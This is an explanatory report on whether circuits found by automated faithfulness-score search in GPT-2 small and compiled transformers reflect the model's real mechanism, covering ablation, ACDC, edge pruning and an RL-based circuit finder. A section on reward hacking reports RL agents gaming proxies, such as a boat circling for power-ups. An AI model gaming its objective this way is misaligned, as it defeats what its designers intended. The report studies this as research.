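# Whether a faithful circuit can be an artefact of the objective it was optimised for, and how to check

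## What is a circuit, and what does a faithfulness score measure?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain what a trained neural network does in terms of its internal parts. Much of the work is finding circuits, which are small parts of the network that, according to the researchers who propose them, each produce one particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name. Researchers found the early circuits in language models through long series of experiments by hand. They now also have algorithms that search a network for a small part with a high score on a measure called faithfulness. Because these algorithms search for a high score, they could in principle return a part other than the one the network uses. Most of the evidence on whether this happens comes from small models, chiefly GPT-2 small, a language model with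 117 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. How much of it carries over to larger models is an open question.

### The computational graph

GPT-2 small takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It has twelve layers. Each layer contains twelve attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and one MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer, which transforms the information at each position separately. The 144 heads and 12 MLP layers share a running total called the residual stream. Each component takes the sum of all earlier components' outputs as its input and adds its own output to that sum.

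Since the input is a sum, one can split it into one contribution per earlier component and draw each contribution as an edge. The components and edges together form the model's computational graph. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. There are so many because every component feeds every later one, and each head has three inputs. The query and key determine where in the text the head attends, and the value determines what it reads there. Of these edges, 31,320 run into heads, 1,014 into MLP layers and 157 into the final output.

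A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. How to divide the model into nodes is a modelling choice, as *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) notes. The graph could instead have a node for each neuron, or a separate node for each component at every position in the text.

### Indirect object identification

The behaviour that researchers have studied most in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification (IOI). Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary". The right answer is the name that occurs only once. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) measures how strongly the model prefers the right name by the logit difference, which is the model's logit (raw score) for "Mary" minus its logit for "John". Across 100,000 such prompts, the average difference was 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the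 right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

Experiments on a circuit also need a corrupted prompt, which keeps the sentence structure but lacks the information that decides the answer. Wang and colleagues use three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to". No name occurs twice, so there is no way to tell which one is the answer. Hanna and colleagues replace only the second "John" with a third name, which leaves "John" and "Mary" roughly equally probable.

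To find the circuit, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output. For each head, they replaced the signal it sends directly to the output with that signal's value on the corrupted prompt, and they kept the heads for which this changed the logit difference a lot. They then used the same method to find the heads that feed those, and ended with 26 heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
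|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and pass on its position |
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | 4 | Use that copy to signal, by another route, that "John" is a repeat |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the end of the prompt, turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
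| Name mover heads | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, mostly "Mary", into the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Push the output away from the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are out of action |

Wang and colleagues expected the behaviour to break when they disabled all three name movers at once, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because backup heads compensated. A head's role after an intervention may therefore differ from its role in the intact model. The study also left every MLP layer in place. The model cannot do the task when every MLP layer after the first is disabled, so the published circuit describes what the heads do but not what the MLP layers contribute.

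### Ablation

To test a circuit, researchers leave it running and disable the rest of the model by replacing the signals outside the circuit. This is called ablation. They replace these signals rather than delete them because the remaining components still need a value at each input.

1. Run the full model on the corrupted prompt and store the output of every component.
2. Run the model again, on the clean prompt.
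3. At the input of each component, use the current signal for every edge inside the circuit and the stored signal for every edge outside it.
4. Compare the final output with that of the full model on the clean prompt.

Hanna and colleagues write step 3 as a formula. The input to a component $v$ is

$$\sum_{e=(u,v)} i_e\, z_u + (1-i_e)\, z'_u ,$$

where the sum runs over the edges into $v$, $i_e$ is 1 if the edge is in the circuit and 0 if not, $z'_u$ is the stored output of the earlier component $u$, and $z_u$ is its output in the current run. With every edge in the circuit this is an ordinary run on the clean prompt; with none it is a run on the corrupted one. There is a subtlety in $z_u$. It is not the value that $u$ has when the intact model reads the clean prompt, because some of $u$'s own inputs may already be replacements. The components of the circuit go on computing, but partly on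 inputs that they would not otherwise have received at that point.

Resampling ablation, used in the steps above, takes the replacement values from another prompt. Mean ablation uses the component's average over many prompts, and zero ablation uses zeros. If a head outputs 4 on the clean prompt, 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 on average, the three methods replace its 4 with 1, 2.5 and 0.

Zero is the simplest choice and probably the hardest to defend. Wang and colleagues point out that it is an arbitrary value, that later components may rely on the average signal as a constant, and that their results with it were noisy. They used means instead, which remove whatever varies from prompt to prompt (which name a head outputs) and keep whatever stays the same (that it outputs a name at all). They took these means over the prompts with three unrelated names, because a mean over ordinary IOI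 prompts would still carry the information that some name is a repeat. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer resampling, on the argument that both zeros and means can push the model into states that no real prompt would bring about. The choice has consequences, since the type of ablation can change which of two circuits scores higher, as Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*

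### The faithfulness score

What remains is to put a number on step 4. A common choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's probabilities for the next token, $p$, and those of the ablated model, $q$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\ln\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} .$$

The KL divergence takes the logarithm of the ratio of the full model's probability to the circuit's for each possible next token, then averages these logarithms, weighted by the full model's probabilities. It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and grows fastest when the circuit gives almost no probability to a token that is likely under the full model.

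A KL divergence is hard to read alone. Conmy and colleagues measured 0.44 for the published IOI circuit, and it is not obvious whether that is a lot. Khadka therefore divides by the divergence that results from cutting every edge:

$$f = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\mathrm{cut}}} .$$

A circuit that reproduces the full model's probabilities exactly gets $f = 1$, and the empty circuit gets $f = 0$. A circuit that does worse than the empty one gets a negative score.

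Suppose, with invented numbers, that only three continuations matter.

| Next token | Full model | Circuit | Every edge cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| John | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Anything else | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

For the circuit, the divergence is $0.8\ln(0.8/0.7) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.1) \approx 0.038$. With every edge cut, the divergence is about 0.347. So $f \approx 1 - 0.038/0.347 \approx 0.89$, and the circuit looks good.

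Other scores compare less of the output. Hanna and colleagues use the task's own measure (for IOI, the logit difference) and compute $(m - b')/(b - b')$, where $m$ is its value for the circuit, $b$ for the full model on clean prompts and $b'$ for the full model on corrupted ones. In the example the logit difference is $\ln 8 \approx 2.08$ for the full model, $\ln 3.5 \approx 1.25$ for the circuit and 0 with every edge cut, so the same circuit now scores 0.60. The two scores differ because the circuit's probabilities as a whole are close to the full model's, but its preference for "Mary" over "John" is two fifths weaker. This second kind of score can exceed 1 if the circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

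A faithfulness score thus depends on the prompts, the form of ablation and the measure as well as the circuit. Wang and colleagues report that the published IOI circuit achieves 87% of the full model's logit difference. Conmy and colleagues rebuilt the circuit as a list of 1,041 edges, tested it on prompts from a single sentence template, and got a logit difference of 3.24, which is 79% of the full model's 4.11.

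### How algorithms search for circuits

GPT-2 small has far too many subgraphs for anyone to score them all, so every method takes some shortcut.

Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), starts from the full graph and moves from the output back towards the input. At each component, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time and measures the KL divergence from the full model after each ablation. If the divergence rises by less than a threshold $\tau$, ACDC removes the edge permanently; otherwise it restores the edge. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit. The method is slow because each test requires a run of the model. In one case, the order of the tests affected the result.

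A faster way is to estimate all the effects at once. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) describes edge attribution patching (EAP), which multiplies the change that ablation would make to an edge's signal by the gradient of the score with respect to that signal. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes as the signal does. Two forward runs and one backward run give an estimate for every edge, and the algorithm keeps the top $k$. The estimates are rough. In a four-layer model, they correlated only weakly with the effects Syed and colleagues measured directly ($R^2 = 0.27$). The method also fails where the gradient is zero, which is always the case for the KL divergence because it is at its minimum in the intact model. Hanna and colleagues' variant, EAP-IG (for integrated gradients), averages the gradient over several points,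 five in their experiments, on the line between the corrupted input and the clean one.

Learned-mask methods choose the whole circuit at once by optimisation. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) give every edge a number between 0 and 1 that sets the blend of its clean and corrupted signals. They freeze the model's weights and adjust these numbers by gradient descent to lower the KL divergence while pushing the share of removed edges towards a target. They then round each number to 0 or 1 to decide whether to keep the edge. Conmy and colleagues had earlier adapted Subnetwork Probing, an older method that learns a mask over components in much the same way. Edge Pruning is one of the few methods with results on models much larger than GPT-2 small. On CodeLlama-13B, which is more than a hundred times larger, it found circuits that matched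 the model's performance on a Boolean logic task with about 0.04% of the edges.

All of these start afresh for each behaviour. Khadka instead trained one policy, a network that outputs the next cut to make, on twelve behaviours in GPT-2 small. The reward favours small circuits whose $f$ stays near a target. The policy begins with the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranks highest. At each step it can remove 1, 3, 10 or 30 edges, remove every remaining edge out of one component, or stop. After each cut, a single run of the model gives the new $f$. The trained policy can also prune the graph for behaviours it was not trained on.

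### Two senses of "faithful"

"Faithfulness" also has an older and more demanding sense. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation of a language-processing system faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction". They contrast this with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. A system trained on human examples to write justifications for a model's decisions may produce very plausible ones, with no guarantee that they have anything to do with how the model decided. For a circuit, the "reasoning process" is the computation that the intact model carries out when it shows the behaviour, or the real mechanism for short.

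A faithfulness score measures whether outputs survive ablation, which is only indirect evidence that the circuit uses the same reasoning process as the model. Linking the two requires the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that this assumption underlies much of the literature, but leave its merits for others to discuss. It is hard to dispute that the same reasoning gives the same predictions, so a low score counts against a circuit unless the ablation itself did the damage. Inferring the same reasoning from a high score requires the converse, that the same predictions imply the same reasoning. This is false in general, since two programs can sort a list by different methods and return the same list every time.

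A circuit consists of the model's own components with their trained weights, which rules out many ways of getting the right answer by accident. Whether it rules out enough is an empirical question that the score alone can't settle. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for circuit discovery, compares six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. The circuit from one of them, CDT, scored a perfect 1.000 under zero ablation, but its top heads included none of the heads in the circuit published by Wang and colleagues. The circuit from EAP scored lower, 0.883, but recovered 60% of them. This was a single run with one random seed, and the published circuit may be incomplete. CDT may have found a part of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues missed, or a set of components that happens to give the right output when everything else is set to zero, and a score of 1.000 is consistent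 with either.

Suppose that, for a given model, behaviour, set of prompts that bring the behaviour out and form of ablation, a search returns a circuit with $f$ close to 1. The question is under what conditions it follows that the intact model uses that circuit to produce the behaviour, and when the circuit is an artefact, one that scores well because of the objective, the ablation or the search and does not describe the real mechanism. Jacovi and Goldberg expect no explanation to be strictly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they ask for faithfulness to be judged by degree. For example, a circuit might contain most of the real mechanism along with much that plays no part in it.

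## Why might optimising the score lead to the wrong circuit?

One reason to expect artefacts comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Its designers often can't write down exactly what they want, so they reward a proxy, something measurable that usually goes along with it. Sometimes the program collects the proxy reward without doing what the designers wanted, which researchers call reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) lists several cases. In a boat-racing game, a program steered its boat in circles to pick up power-ups instead of following the race track. In a case closer to the subject of this report, an automated search for an electronic circuit that oscillates returned one with no oscillator of its own. It produced the right output by the wrong mechanism,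 picking up radio signals from the oscillators of nearby computers.

The same reasoning applies to a search for circuits in a neural network:

1. The goal is the real mechanism.
2. The faithfulness score measures only how well a circuit preserves the model's output under ablation.
3. The search keeps whatever raises the score.
4. So wherever a higher score and a closer match to the real mechanism come apart, the search follows the score.

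Geng and colleagues point out that a better search does not help, because even a perfect one would return the highest-scoring circuit, whether or not that circuit was the real mechanism. The argument does not establish how often a high-scoring circuit fails to match the real mechanism.

### When is a proxy hackable?

Skalse and colleagues compare a true reward with a proxy by looking at how each ranks policies, where a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the total true reward that a policy $\pi$ collects on average, and $J_2(\pi)$ for the total proxy reward. The two rewards are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

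$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A proxy reward is hackable on a set of policies if the set contains a pair, $\pi'$ and $\pi$, where moving from $\pi'$ to $\pi$ raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable.

Their simplest example is a robot that cleans some subset of three rooms, much as a circuit keeps some subset of a model's edges. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the robot may neglect the kitchen, but a set of rooms that scores higher on this proxy never scores lower on the true reward. If the owner rewards only the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but lower on the true reward (1 against 2). A proxy can therefore leave something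 out and still be safe to optimise, though it's hard to tell in advance which omissions are harmless.

The main theorem is much more restrictive. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, roughly a policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. On such a set, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank all policies in the same order or one gives every policy the same value. The theorem covers the set of all policies and also the set of all policies whose proxy reward is close to the best possible, so considering only policies that already do well on the proxy doesn't help.

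The proof uses the fact that a policy's total reward is a weighted sum. Each term is the average number of times the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits counting for less, multiplied by the reward for that action in that state. If these counts are used as coordinates, each policy is a point. Policies with equal true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do policies with equal proxy reward. Two such surfaces through the same point either coincide or cross. If they cross, there is a wedge between them where the true reward is lower than at the point and the proxy reward is higher. An open set extends in every direction around the point, so it contains a policy in that wedge.

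### MechRL and its reward

Khadka's MechRL finds circuits by reinforcement learning, so reward hacking is a literal risk. Khadka warns that MechRL's circuits could score highly and still be artefacts of the reward, and runs three checks on them. One check tests whether they contain the components that earlier researchers found by hand.

The policy trains on four variants of each of three behaviours in GPT-2 small: IOI; greater-than, where the model continues "The war lasted from 1812 to 18" with a number above 12; and docstring completion, where it names the next argument in a Python function's documentation. Each attempt starts from 3,000 candidate edges and lasts at most 150 actions. Before each action, the policy receives the EAP-IG estimate for every edge, the layers and types of the components it joins, and the current $f$, which Khadka computes on twenty pairs of prompts. It receives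 no description of what any component computes. Training took 1,200 rounds of 512 actions, or about 600,000 runs of GPT-2 small.

The reward comes from a number that Khadka calls the potential of a circuit:

$$\Phi(f,k) = w\left(1-\frac{k}{K}\right) - \lambda\,\max(0,\ \tau - f).$$

Here $k$ is the number of edges left, $K = 3{,}000$ is the number at the start, and $\tau$ is a target for $f$, which Khadka sets to the $f$ of the full candidate set. The weights are $w = 1$ and $\lambda = 5$. The first term grows as the circuit shrinks, up to a maximum of 1. The second is a penalty for falling short of the target, and it is zero for any circuit that reaches it. Each cut earns the change in $\Phi$ that it causes, and stopping earns nothing. (There is also a small fine, 0.01, for trying to cut an edge that is already gone.)

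Khadka describes the target as a nearly hard constraint, but with these weights a circuit can make up for missing it slightly by having fewer edges. Cutting 300 edges adds $300/3{,}000 = 0.10$ to the first term. This is enough to offset a fall in $f$ of 0.02 below the target, which lowers the score by $5 \times 0.02 = 0.10$.

Khadka tested the trained policy on seven new behaviours. One is a simple syllogism, in which the model continues "Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is" with "true". The full candidate set has $f = 0.93$ on this task, so $\tau = 0.93$, and the potentials are as follows.

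| Circuit | Edges | $f$ | Size term | Penalty | $\Phi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full candidate set | 3,000 | 0.93 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From the trained policy | 1,175 | 0.826 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| After 80 more rounds of training on this behaviour | 290 | 0.920 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| Empty circuit | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4.65 | −3.65 |

The circuit with 1,175 edges has a higher potential than the full candidate set, although it reproduces the model's output noticeably less well. Raising $\lambda$ shifts the balance towards reproducing the output, but no choice of $w$, $\lambda$ or $\tau$ makes the potential depend on which mechanism the model actually uses. Two circuits with the same $k$ and the same $f$ have the same potential, even if the model uses only one of them.

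Khadka treats the $f$ of the full candidate set as a ceiling, the most that any circuit drawn from it can reach. For a second syllogism ("Statement A and B are opposite. A is true. B is", answer "false"), Khadka's tables give a ceiling of 0.92, but after further training the policy returned a circuit of 700 edges with an $f$ of 0.943. Removing 2,300 edges had apparently brought the output closer to the full model's. The value of $f$ is the same whether those edges are also of no use in the intact model, or are useful there and do damage only when some 29,000 other edges carry signals from the corrupted prompt.

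### Why reward shaping offers no protection

Khadka rewards changes in $\Phi$ rather than $\Phi$ itself, arguing that this gives the policy feedback at every step without changing which circuit is optimal. The idea comes from reward shaping, which adds extra rewards to guide a learner that would otherwise get feedback too rarely. The danger is that the learner pursues the extra rewards instead of the original goal. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describes an experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for riding a bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The learner rode in circles around its starting point.

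Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extras are safe. Assign a potential $\Phi(s)$ to every state $s$, and for a move from $s$ to $s'$ pay the extra reward

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the number by which rewards shrink with each step of delay. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the bicycle loses on the way back whatever it gained on the way out, so a full circle earns nothing extra. With extras of this form, a policy is optimal for the shaped reward exactly when it is optimal for the original one. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of extra can change the optimum, unless one makes further assumptions about the environment.

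In MechRL the changes in $\Phi$ cancel in the same way. Over an attempt with $T$ cuts they add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\right) = \Phi_T - \Phi_0 = \Phi_T ,$$

since $\Phi$ is 0 for the full candidate set. The total is the potential of the returned circuit, just as if Khadka had paid nothing until the end and then $\Phi_T$ in one sum. Paying step by step makes learning easier and leaves the best circuit as it was. But "best" here means "with the highest $\Phi$". If an artefact has the highest $\Phi$, it is still the optimum after shaping. The theorem is a guarantee that the extras will not distort the stated objective, and it has no bearing on whether the objective was the right one to state.

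Strictly speaking, the guarantee does not even cover MechRL as Khadka ran it. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives the condition that the discount in the shaping term must match the discount in the learner's total reward. Khadka trained with $\gamma = 0.99$ but left $\gamma$ out of the step reward. Rearranging the discounted sum gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\left(\Phi_{t+1}-\Phi_t\right) = \gamma^{T-1}\,\Phi_T + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\gamma^{t-1}\,\Phi_t ,$$

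which is a weighted average of $\Phi$ over every circuit that the policy passes through. An attempt lasts about 150 steps, so the final circuit has a weight of only $0.99^{149} \approx 0.22$. Training therefore favoured large early cuts as well as a good final circuit. This probably matters little in practice, and it is a separate problem from the missing mechanism.

### How much does the argument prove?

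Applying the definition of hackability to circuits requires a true reward, meaning a number for how well a circuit matches the real mechanism. Researchers have no agreed formula for this. One candidate is the share of a known circuit's components that the discovered circuit contains, but this ignores the edges between components and does not penalise components that play no role. A measure that counts edges or penalises surplus components could rank the same two circuits in the opposite order, so whether a given score is hackable may depend on the formula chosen.

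Even with a formula, the main theorem would prove less than it seems to, because two rewards can count as hackable even when the highest-scoring circuit is also the best match. Suppose three circuits match the mechanism to degrees 0, 0.5 and 1, and have scores of 0, 0.9 and 1, so the score ranks them correctly. A policy that always returns the middle circuit has an average score of 0.9 and an average match of 0.5. A policy that returns the best circuit 60% of the time and the worst circuit 40% of the time averages 0.6 on both. The first policy has the higher score but the lower match, so the two rewards, score and match, count as hackable.

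In circuit discovery, the score has to rank only finitely many circuits. Skalse and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for finite sets of policies. If the policies differ in what they do, then for any true reward there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks them exactly as the true reward does nor gives them all the same value. A safe but imperfect score for circuits may therefore exist, but the proof gives no reason to think that the KL divergence or the logit difference is such a score.

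Skalse and colleagues call hackability "far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition covers every pair of policies that the two rewards rank differently, including pairs that no search would ever find. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) has a definition closer to practice, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes as less strict. On this definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy collects less true reward than some base policy. For circuits, a natural base would be the circuit of equal size made up of the edges with the highest EAP-IG estimates. Khadka compared MechRL's circuits with these base circuits and found that MechRL's had at least as high an $f$ on nine behaviours out of ten. But this comparison covers only scores. To detect reward hacking, one would have to compare how well the two kinds of circuit match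 the real mechanism.

A circuit search can only keep or cut edges of the trained model, which may leave far less room to exploit the score than a boat race does. But 3,000 candidate edges still allow $2^{3000}$ subsets, or about $10^{903}$, and $f$ depends only on what each subset does to the output on a small set of prompts. Some subsets are therefore probably artefacts that get the output right by a route the model doesn't take, though this doesn't establish that searches commonly return them.

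### Does harder optimisation make artefacts likelier?

If optimising the score produces artefacts, one might expect the methods that optimise it hardest to return the most. Methods differ a good deal in how hard they optimise it.

| Method | How it uses the score | Effort per behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| EAP and EAP-IG | Estimate each edge's effect on the score from gradients | A few runs of the model |
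| ACDC | Measures the effect of each edge it considers cutting | About 3,400 to 19,900 runs in Khadka's experiments |
| MechRL | Trains on changes in the score, then returns the circuit with the highest $f$ from sixteen attempts | About 2,500 runs, after about 600,000 in training |
| Learned masks | Adjust every edge at once to improve the score | Up to 300 updates in Geng and colleagues' experiments |

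The number of runs is a poor measure of how hard a method optimises, because one update of a learned mask uses a gradient for every edge, while one run of ACDC tests a single edge. Learned masks are probably the strongest optimisers, since they can adjust many edges jointly and optimise the score directly. EAP is the weakest, since it can pick its edges without scoring a whole circuit.

Outside interpretability, the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports Gao and colleagues' finding that the gap between proxy reward and true reward grows with the strength of the optimisation. But the result can still improve as the gap grows. Suppose a circuit's score is its match with the mechanism plus an unrelated error, and both vary from circuit to circuit along bell curves of the same width. On average, half of the winning circuit's lead over a typical circuit then comes from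 a better match, and half comes from error. Both halves grow as the search compares more circuits, so the winner tends to match the mechanism better even though its score overstates that match by more.

Optimisation makes the circuit worse only if high scores come increasingly from scoring errors that go with a poor match. This happens in reinforcement learning, where *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the true reward commonly rises at first and then falls as optimisation of a proxy continues. Stopping early is one remedy, but it can sacrifice some true reward. However, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that an imperfect proxy does not have to produce this curve. For example, a proxy that is too high by the same constant everywhere does no harm, because it leaves the ranking unchanged. The effect depends on whether the errors favour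 the things that optimisation selects.

A strong optimiser may be more likely than a weak one to find a combination of edges whose signals happen to add up to the right output while the rest of the model carries corrupted signals. But a weak method such as EAP relies on rough estimates, so it may leave out edges that the real mechanism needs. It is not obvious which effect is larger.

Geng and colleagues tested whether the worse of two circuits can get the better score, but their experiments are also relevant here. They ran four methods thirty times on each task and made every circuit the same size as the published one. They then used resampling ablation to measure how often each circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts. For greater-than, they measured how often the answer was a valid year. The table gives the averages in per cent. The docstring task uses a four-layer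 model without MLP layers, and the other three use GPT-2 small.

| Task | Published circuit | EAP | EAP-IG | ACDC | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 99.0 | 90.5 | 98.1 | 94.7 | 85.6 |
| Greater-than | 99.7 | 95.8 | 99.7 | 98.7 | 99.8 |
| Docstring | 34.0 | 27.9 | 34.5 | 36.0 | 37.2 |
| Acronyms | 87.7 | 84.3 | 83.0 | 85.5 | 33.1 |

The learned mask did best on two tasks and worst on the other two, so harder optimisation did not steadily produce worse circuits. The mask's collapse on acronyms looks like the overoptimisation that the argument predicts, but it could also have come from too little optimisation, since Geng and colleagues stopped after at most 300 updates, or from what was lost when they forced the result down to eight attention heads. They also acknowledge that a circuit can agree with the model on new prompts without being the model's mechanism, so the tasks where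 the learned mask came first are only weak evidence against the argument.

The 80 extra rounds of training on a single behaviour raised $f$ for most of the seven held-out behaviours. MechRL could have provided a cleaner comparison by checking whether the match with the known components rose or fell as well, but Khadka reports that check only for the less heavily optimised circuits from before the extra training. A direct test would measure the match with the real mechanism as the score rises during one search, which requires a model whose mechanism is known.

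## What happens in models whose mechanism is known?

The published circuit for IOI in GPT-2 small was inferred from experiments and may be wrong, so nobody knows the real mechanism for certain. To check a circuit search properly, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know beforehand. They can write the weights themselves or train a network to contain a circuit they chose.

### Compiling a program into weights

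*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the same type of network as GPT-2 small. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. Others, for each position, select a set of positions and average their values, as an attention head does.

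One of the programs computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x" at each position. For the input a, x, b, x, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP layer writes 1 wherever there is an "x" and 0 elsewhere, and an attention head in the next layer averages these numbers over the positions so far. The network's other attention layer and other MLP layer do nothing. Each variable has its own dimensions in the residual stream, so anyone can read off the mechanism.

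Most of the weights in such networks are zero, which is not very realistic, so Lindner and colleagues tried compressing them. They froze the compiled weights and trained a matrix that squeezes the residual stream into fewer dimensions, penalising wrong outputs and departures from the original signals at each layer. The program above went from 14 dimensions to 6 without performing worse. A program that sorts numbers also kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its signals no longer matched the original ones. Their average cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. The original network marks each number's target position by switching on one of several dimensions, whereas the compressed one seems to encode the position as a single quantity. So the compressed network gets the right answers with a different intermediate step, even though the objective penalised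 departures from the original signals.

### ACDC on two compiled programs

Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on the program that computes the share of "x" tokens and on another that reverses a list. They wrote out the two mechanisms as sets of 10 and 15 edges and measured how well ACDC separated these from all other edges as they varied its threshold. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is 1 if some threshold recovers every correct edge and no others, and about 0.5 for guessing. The table compares ACDC with Subnetwork Probing, the learned-mask method that they adapted. For the last three tasks, the standard is a circuit that researchers found by hand.

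| Task | ACDC, zero ablation | ACDC, resampling | Learned mask, zero ablation | Learned mask, resampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" (compiled) | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.829 | 0.525 |
| Reversing a list (compiled) | 1.000 | 0.200 | 0.801 | 0.193 |
| Docstring | 0.906 | 0.982 | 0.428 | 0.937 |
| Greater-than | 0.701 | 0.853 | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| IOI | 0.539 | 0.869 | 0.486 | 0.823 |

With zero ablation, ACDC recovered both compiled mechanisms perfectly at any threshold above zero. With resampling, it did poorly on the same networks. An area under the curve of 0.200 is not necessarily worse than chance, however, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve pessimistically between the points they measured. Only the form of ablation differed between the two cases, so it determined whether ACDC found the real mechanism.

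Part of the reason is probably that resampling cannot detect a signal that is the same on every prompt. If an edge carries only a token's position, its value doesn't change between prompts, so resampling it has no effect and ACDC cuts it. Conmy and colleagues noticed this and scrambled the position information in the corrupted prompts, but ACDC still did poorly. Other constants may have caused the remaining errors, since compiled networks also contain a dimension that is always 1. Zero ablation does remove constants, and it also suits these networks because zero usually means that a variable is absent.

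Resampling did better than zero ablation on the three language-model tasks. A researcher who had chosen whichever ablation method worked better on compiled programs would therefore have chosen the worse one for GPT-2 small, if the hand-found circuits are roughly right.

Conmy and colleagues also built a one-layer transformer in which an artefact is easy to follow. Two attention heads, with outputs $x$ and $y$, feed an MLP layer that computes

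$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x - y),$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The result is 1 if either head outputs 1, and on the only prompt both do. ACDC sets the first head's signal to zero, sees no change because the second head is enough, and removes the edge. It then tries the second head, sees the output drop to 0, and keeps it. The resulting circuit reproduces the output perfectly but contains only half of the mechanism. The learned mask also found only one of the two heads, along with some parts that play no role.

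### Training a network to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) provides 86 small transformers, each trained to contain a specified circuit. Of these, 85 implement RASP programs and one implements a simplified IOI circuit. The training method builds on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the program to a component of the network. During training, the value of a step and the activation of its matching component are both replaced with their values on the same second input, and any difference between the program's output and the network's is penalised.

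This method never resamples components that have no step assigned to them. Suppose that the program computes $3x + 2$ and that the network adds up three components, $A = 3x + 2$, $B = x$ and $C = -x$, of which only $A$ should matter. $B$ and $C$ cancel, so resampling $A$ always gives the right answer and the method penalises nothing. But resampling $B$ or $C$ alone changes the output. Gupta and colleagues found that in networks trained with the earlier method, components outside the intended circuit often changed the output. Their stricter version also resamples those components and penalises any change in the answer. They trained every network until it passed both checks on all the validation inputs.

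We know a compiled network's mechanism by construction, but an InterpBench network's only as far as these resampling checks can establish it. Under mean ablation, too, only components of the intended circuit had an effect. Under zero ablation, some components outside the circuit also had an effect. Gupta and colleagues take this as a possible sign that the circuits are not entirely true, or as further evidence that zero ablation is unreliable.

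Gupta and colleagues compared five search methods on 16 of the networks. ACDC recovered the known edges better than EAP and both versions of Subnetwork Probing, one of which masks components and the other edges. EAP-IG did about as well as ACDC. Earlier comparisons on circuits found by hand had not shown a clear difference between ACDC and Subnetwork Probing, but here ACDC clearly did better than the component version ($p \approx 0.0004$). This may partly reflect how the networks were made. Gupta and colleagues found that they had very small gradients, possibly because they were trained to a perfect score, and this could handicap gradient-based methods such as EAP and learned masks. Networks with known circuits can also be used to test whether a faithfulness score ranks two circuits correctly, which is a separate question from how well a search method performs.

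### Cross-layer transcoders

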